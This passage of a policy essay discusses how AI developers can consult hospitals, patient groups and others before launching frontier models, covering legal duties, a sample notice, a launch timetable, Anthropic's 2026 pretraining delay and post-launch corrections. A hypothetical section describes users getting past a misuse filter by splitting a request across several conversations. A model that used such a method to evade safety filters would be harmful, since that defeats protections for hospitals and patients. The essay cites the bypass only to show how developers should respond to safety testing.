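Other duties fall on the organisations that use a model. Article 27 of the AI Act will require certain deployers of high-risk AI systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. The developer of the underlying model has this duty only if it deploys such a system itself. National employment law may require an employer to consult its workers before introducing a system that changes or monitors their work. This can apply to a developer that introduces such a system for its own staff.

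A developer can also create a duty to consult by promising to do so. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a company that promises in its framework to consult before each launch could break the law by skipping the consultation. A promise in a blog post carries less legal risk, but a state could still argue that the company misled the public.

### Decisions that a court could review

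In *Santos*, the islanders won by challenging the regulator's acceptance of a drilling plan. People worried about an AI model have no equivalent decision to challenge, because neither the three state laws nor the AI Act requires an official to approve a launch.

The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, and the US government used an export control order against two Anthropic models in June 2026. The developer is the obvious party to challenge an order like that. Customers or hospitals that depended on the model could also try, but they would have to show that they had a right to sue and that officials owed them a hearing. Executive Order 14409 would not help them, because it gives nobody a right to enforce it.

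Affected people have a better chance of being consulted in two other situations. A federal agency that turned the secret testing framework into a binding rule would generally have to publish a proposal and take comments. A public body that adopts a model may also have to consult its residents. If an English council replaced its benefits advisers with a chatbot, residents might be able to rely on the *Gunning* requirements, but their claim would be against the council.

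*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing the frontier. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block a release or an internal deployment if they found the risk unacceptable. People exposed to a model would then have an official decision to challenge. But consulting them is not one of the five principles, so unless legislators added it, a court might find that the regulator had no duty to hear them.

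### Using the court standards voluntarily

A developer can identify the affected people by going through its risk assessment and asking who would be hurt if each safeguard failed. For a model that is good at hacking, the list might include patients, hospital staff, customers of a small water company and volunteers who maintain open-source software. A developer can't contact every patient, but it can easily find patient groups and hospital associations. The courts in *Santos* and *Haida* also suggest that developers should contact people through the groups they already belong to and do more for those who face severe harm.

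The developer should also consult communities affected by risks other than security. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic told investors that regular use of its product could affect mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour in ways that nobody fully understands yet, and that the risks to minors may be particularly acute. The developer of a general chatbot should therefore consult parents, teachers and young people. A company would find it hard to explain why it had not consulted a group named in its own prospectus.

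Before it writes to anyone, the developer should decide what the replies can change. At least one of the following should still be open:

- who gets access, for example whether the strongest cyber functions go only to vetted users;
- which safeguards are on at launch, and how a hospital can report a failure at night;
- the launch date, or the time between a warning and the launch.

If all of these are fixed, the developer should send a notice and call it one.

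People then need the main evidence, the options the company rejected and its reasons. They also need to know which safeguards already exist. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has a useful way to show this. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), adopted in March for public consultation, asks companies to label each safeguard as planned, partially implemented or implemented. "Implemented" means the safeguard works in the live environment and there is evidence for it. By that standard, hardly any new safeguard counts as implemented before launch, so a consultation document that lists safeguards without labels would give people too much confidence in them.

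A notice to hospital associations about a hypothetical model could read:

> We plan to launch a model on 1 March that finds and exploits flaws in hospital software faster than our earlier models. A filter is partially in place, but expert testers got past it in 4 of 200 attempts. We could limit the cyber functions to vetted users, or warn hospitals earlier and give them more time to install patches. We have considered removing these functions, but security teams would lose them too. What would you need, and what have we missed? Please reply by 8 February. Our head of deployment can change the access rules and the date.

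How long people need to respond depends on who they are. In *Eisai*, the court allowed 42 days to companies and patient groups that wanted to check an economic model. Hospital managers who only have to choose between access rules could manage with less, but a patient group run by volunteers may meet only once a month. Four to six weeks is reasonable. Paying small organisations for their time also helps, because they will otherwise put the request aside.

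Someone with the power to change the launch should read the replies. Such a person was the main thing missing in the Trans Mountain case. The developer should then publish the main points people made, what it changed in response, and why it rejected the rest. Two sentences in reply to each serious point are enough.

If a developer cites a public-input exercise as proof of consultation, a reviewer should ask what question the participants were given. Asking a thousand people how a chatbot should discuss politics may improve the chatbot, but it is not consultation on whether, when or to whom the company should release a particular model. The reviewer should also ask the developer to name one decision that the replies changed.

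### Speed, secrecy and other objections

Most of a five-week consultation can run while the government tests the model, in which case it may not delay the launch. Developers will say that they cannot spare the time, and a five-week delay would be a real setback. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But companies have accepted longer delays for other reasons. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei says Anthropic held back Mythos for four months for safety.

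A stronger objection is that competitors can learn from a consultation document what is coming, and attackers can learn where to look. The developer can describe the consequences of an attack without giving the method, and it can share sensitive details with a few representatives who sign a confidentiality agreement. But representatives who may not talk to their members cannot find out what they think. A listed company also has to be careful with dates, because people who learn of a launch date early may hold information that traders would pay for. Anthropic's shares, for example, rose by about 7 percent on the morning it announced a delay. A developer could avoid this problem by publishing the planned date.

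The people who reply may not represent the people at risk. Haringey got fewer than 4 replies for every 100 households it wrote to. A developer should therefore use replies to learn facts it did not have, rather than count them as votes. One reply is enough to reveal, for example, that a hospital's software supplier installs updates only once a quarter. The developer should also publish who took part and who did not, and telephone the groups that are missing.

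Critics may suspect that the consultation is for show. The blogger thezvi makes a similar complaint about safety frameworks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that by writing a framework for SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy, Anthropic showed that it would use one document to comply with the law and another "for real". Keeping two documents does not prove bad faith, since a legal text and an internal policy may need different detail. But a consultation could have a similar split, with one team collecting views when another has already decided. The best protection is to publish which decisions are still open and who is in charge before the first reply arrives, so that outsiders can compare this with the result.

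### A timetable for a launch on 1 March 2027

The developer in this example is large, has signed the EU Code and operates in California, New York and Illinois. It approved the training run on 1 September 2026. It plans to give access to the US government from 16 January 2027 and to trusted partners from 15 February, then launch on 1 March.

| Latest or planned date | Step | What determines the date |
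|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | Notice to the European Commission | Two weeks after the developer knows the model will cross the threshold |
| 4 January 2027 | Consultation opens; request to the data protection authority, if Article 36 applies | The developer's choice; eight weeks before launch |
| 16 January | US government access begins | Agreement; up to 30 days before partner access |
| 8 February | Consultation closes | The developer's choice |
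| 12 February | Developer decides on changes, answers the replies and briefs partners | The developer's choice |
| 15 February | Partner access begins | Agreement with the government |
| 1 March | Public launch; Model Report or interim report; transparency reports for the three states | By the time of launch |
| 22 March | Full Model Report, if the developer sent an interim one | 15 business days after launch |

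Developers send the three states summaries of internal-use risk on a separate schedule, usually every three months. New York requires a developer to file its disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating the model there, which may mean filing at the start of January.

The table looks tidy, but several steps get in each other's way.

The partner preview may count as a release. If the partners use the model for ordinary work rather than evaluation, the transparency report is probably due on 15 February, and the Model Report may be due then too if any partners are in the EU. The developer can finish both reports two weeks earlier or restrict the partners in writing to evaluation.

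An evaluator who starts with the partners on 15 February has only ten weekdays, half of the 20 that the EU Code considers appropriate. To have all 20 by 26 February, the evaluator would have to start on 1 February, during the government's head start. It is unclear whether the order treats evaluators as trusted partners, so the developer should ask the government to agree in writing to an earlier start. Otherwise the launch should move to 15 March at the earliest. The government's own 30 days contain only 19 working days, because 16 January is a Saturday and the following Monday is a federal holiday.

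The data protection review could take longest. If the authority uses its six extra weeks, the developer should have filed by 23 November 2026. A developer that files on 4 December may have to wait until 12 March, or longer if the authority stops the clock. If the risky data handling begins with the partner preview, even the eight-week deadline falls on 21 December. The authority cannot speed up its review just because partners are waiting, so this is the filing to check first.

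The consultation also has to start before the evidence is complete. By 8 February, the government may have found something classified, and partners will not have started testing. The developer should tell participants that tests are still running and promise to update them if a result changes what it told them, without implying that officials are satisfied.

### A test on 20 February contradicts the draft

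Suppose a partner discovers on 20 February that users can get past the filter by splitting a request across several conversations. This works in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30 percent. The draft transparency report gives the failure rate from the earlier test, which was 4 in 200, or 2 percent. The new test is small, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 17 to 47 percent, so chance does not explain the difference. The draft would now mislead its readers, and the hospitals answered the consultation using the old figure.

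20 February is a Saturday, and five working days remain before the launch. The developer should act in this order:

1. **20 February.** Stop work on publishing the draft, save the logs and check whether the model reached any real system. A failure inside a test does not normally count as a reportable incident. If the model did reach a real system and the event meets the legal definitions, the deadlines for incident reports apply, including the 72 hours in New York and Illinois.
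2. **22 February.** Send a written correction to the US government, the other partners and the evaluators. Partners come first if the model can act on their systems.
3. **22 to 24 February.** Change the filter and test the version that will go on sale, with new requests as well as the 12 that worked.
4. **24 February.** Decide whether to keep the date, and record who decided and why.

The developer may still be able to release a version without the cyber functions on 1 March, if tests show that it can separate them reliably. If the filter was a main reason for accepting the risk and nobody has properly tested the repair, the developer should postpone the release. A developer should not use the Code's extra 15 business days for the full Model Report to launch before it knows whether the filter works.

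The hospitals need another chance to answer. They could easily have new arguments after a jump from 2 to 30 percent, which was one of the court's concerns in the *Law Society* case. A second round on this one point, from 24 February to 10 March, would be enough, and the launch could follow on 15 March. All the reports should then give both results and explain how the tests differed, because readers who see only the repaired filter's score would not learn how the first filter failed.

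The delay could be much longer if the model had instead revealed personal data from its training. The developer would then have to review its impact assessment, since Article 35(11) requires a review at least when the risk changes. If the review led to a new Article 36 request on 22 February, the first eight weeks would end on 19 April.

### Anthropic moves a date

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a security incident or a credible concern about one.

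Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes two decisions by Anthropic, to postpone the pretraining of one model and to pause the general release of new frontier models. The two are easy to confuse. Johnson attached the six weeks to a public release, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also described a pause in a release. The pause on releases has no end date. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei ties it to the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, which were not yet good enough. He also says Anthropic delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that existing models stayed available.

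Anthropic explained unusually well what the extra time was for. Mathur reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These details are more useful than a statement that a company "needs more time", because an evaluator with access could check each one.

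The condition for ending the delay is much vaguer. Amodei said Anthropic could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but he did not publish a test for deciding this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. It still accepts that there was some delay, because a company risks legal trouble if it lies in a prospectus. That is a fair reason to believe in the delay, but it does not show whether the safety work is finished. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could report on that if the company let them, though thezvi doubts that they can see everything an employee can.

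A developer can answer this objection with little effort by recording its dates in advance. The EDPB's template has a field for the estimated launch date and a log of changes. If a company filed such a date with a regulator and later moved it, the regulator would have proof of both dates.

Investors heard about the delay before the public did. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic's share-offering documents disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches dates the filing to 26 October, five weeks before the essay, and treats the delay in the filing and the one in the essay as the same, which seems likely. Although the filing was public, few patients or hospital managers read the risk section of a prospectus. A developer that must disclose a fact to investors should consider who else needs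 to hear it in plain language that day.

Nolan reports that the company's share price rose 7 percent, although Tech Trenches notes that an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it. The rise is weak evidence that investors like delays, but it does count against the assumption that investors always punish them.

Amodei gave security and alignment as his reasons for the delay, and did not present it as a response to affected people. The case therefore shows that a company can choose to move a date, but it is not evidence that consultation has ever led to such a change. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. A wait of that length would allow time for a proper consultation.

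### Correcting documents after launch

Some facts about a model emerge only after its public release. The New Republic quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it may discover new capabilities after deployment and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model. A developer should therefore decide before launch who will correct each document and how quickly.

| Document | When to correct it | Deadline |
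|---|---|---|
| Transparency report or system card | A statement turns out to be wrong | As soon as the developer has confirmed the error |
| Transparency report | The developer substantially modifies the model | By the time it deploys the new version |
| Safety framework | The developer makes a material change | Within 30 days in California, with reasons |
| Model Report | The reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold | Five business days after the company approves the update, and before it releases a change that undermines those reasons |
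| EU incident report | The investigation continues or ends | At least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
| Data protection impact assessment | The risk changes | No fixed number of days |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Its capabilities or limitations change | The AI Act requires it to be up to date |
| Government and partner briefings | An answer that recipients relied on changes | Voluntary; the same day if someone is in danger |
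| Response to a consultation | The developer changes a safeguard, access rule or date that it promised | Voluntary; before the change takes effect |

The Model Report in the example also needs an update by 1 September 2027 if the model is still among the developer's most capable, even if nothing has gone wrong.

One new fact often affects several documents. The hospital filter's failure rate, for example, could appear in the system card, the Model Report, a letter to partners and the consultation response. The developer should keep a list of every place where it has used an important figure, and correct the figure in all of them at once. This matters more for a company with two safety frameworks, since it could update its own policy and forget the version it published for California.

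Each correction should give the date, the old statement, the new one and the reason, and the old version should stay online. The developer should send the correction directly to everyone who received the original, because a hospital that read the original may not check a change log months later. "Updated for clarity" is not an acceptable reason if the facts have changed. A proper entry for the filter would be: "On 6 May we found that the filter fails more often in Spanish than in English. Our report of 15 March gave only the English result. Hospitals should keep the additional login step in place until we publish a new test."
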